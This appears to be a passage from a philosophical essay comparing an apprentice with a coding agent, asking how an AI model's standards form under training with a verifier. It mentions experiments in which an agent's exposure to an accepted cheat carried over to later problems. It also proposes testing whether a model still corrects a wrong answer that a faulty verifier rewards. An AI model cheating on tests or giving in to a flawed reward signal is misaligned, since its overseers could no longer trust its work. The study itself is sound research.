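Most current agents still differ from people in how long they retain a lesson. An apprentice who learns that a terminal has overheated can work differently for years afterwards. A coding agent usually loses such a lesson at the end of the session unless the scaffold saves it. In Vaid's experiments, exposure to an accepted cheat affected behavior on the next problem in the same conversation, but Vaid leaves open whether it would produce a lasting change. Developers can give an agent notes or train it on its past sessions,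 so the difference is due to current design and is not permanent.

The apprentice is also accountable in ways an agent is not. If the apprentice's wiring causes a fire, the apprentice can lose work, defend what they did or campaign to change the rules. When an agent writes bad code, people blame the developer or user, and the agent normally has no say in which tests a project adopts. On Brandom's account this difference is decisive. On the other accounts it matters mainly because people come to understand their standards through years of giving and hearing reasons. An agent may have gained some of that understanding from text, without taking part in those exchanges.

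The apprentice also cared about things before meeting the inspector, such as earning a living and not hurting anyone, and can use these concerns to judge whether the inspector's rules make sense. If everything a model treats as important came from training with a verifier, the model would have no comparable basis for finding fault with the verifier.

But before that training begins, present models have learned from human writing, which contains arithmetic, the calendar and many complaints about bad inspectors. This may give them something like the apprentice's earlier concerns, or only the ability to describe such concerns. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning to find out where an emulated stake came from. One could do the same with a faulty verifier that rewards a model for returning 29 days for February 2100, checking at each stage of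 training whether the model still objects to that answer and whether it still corrects it when nothing rewards the correction.
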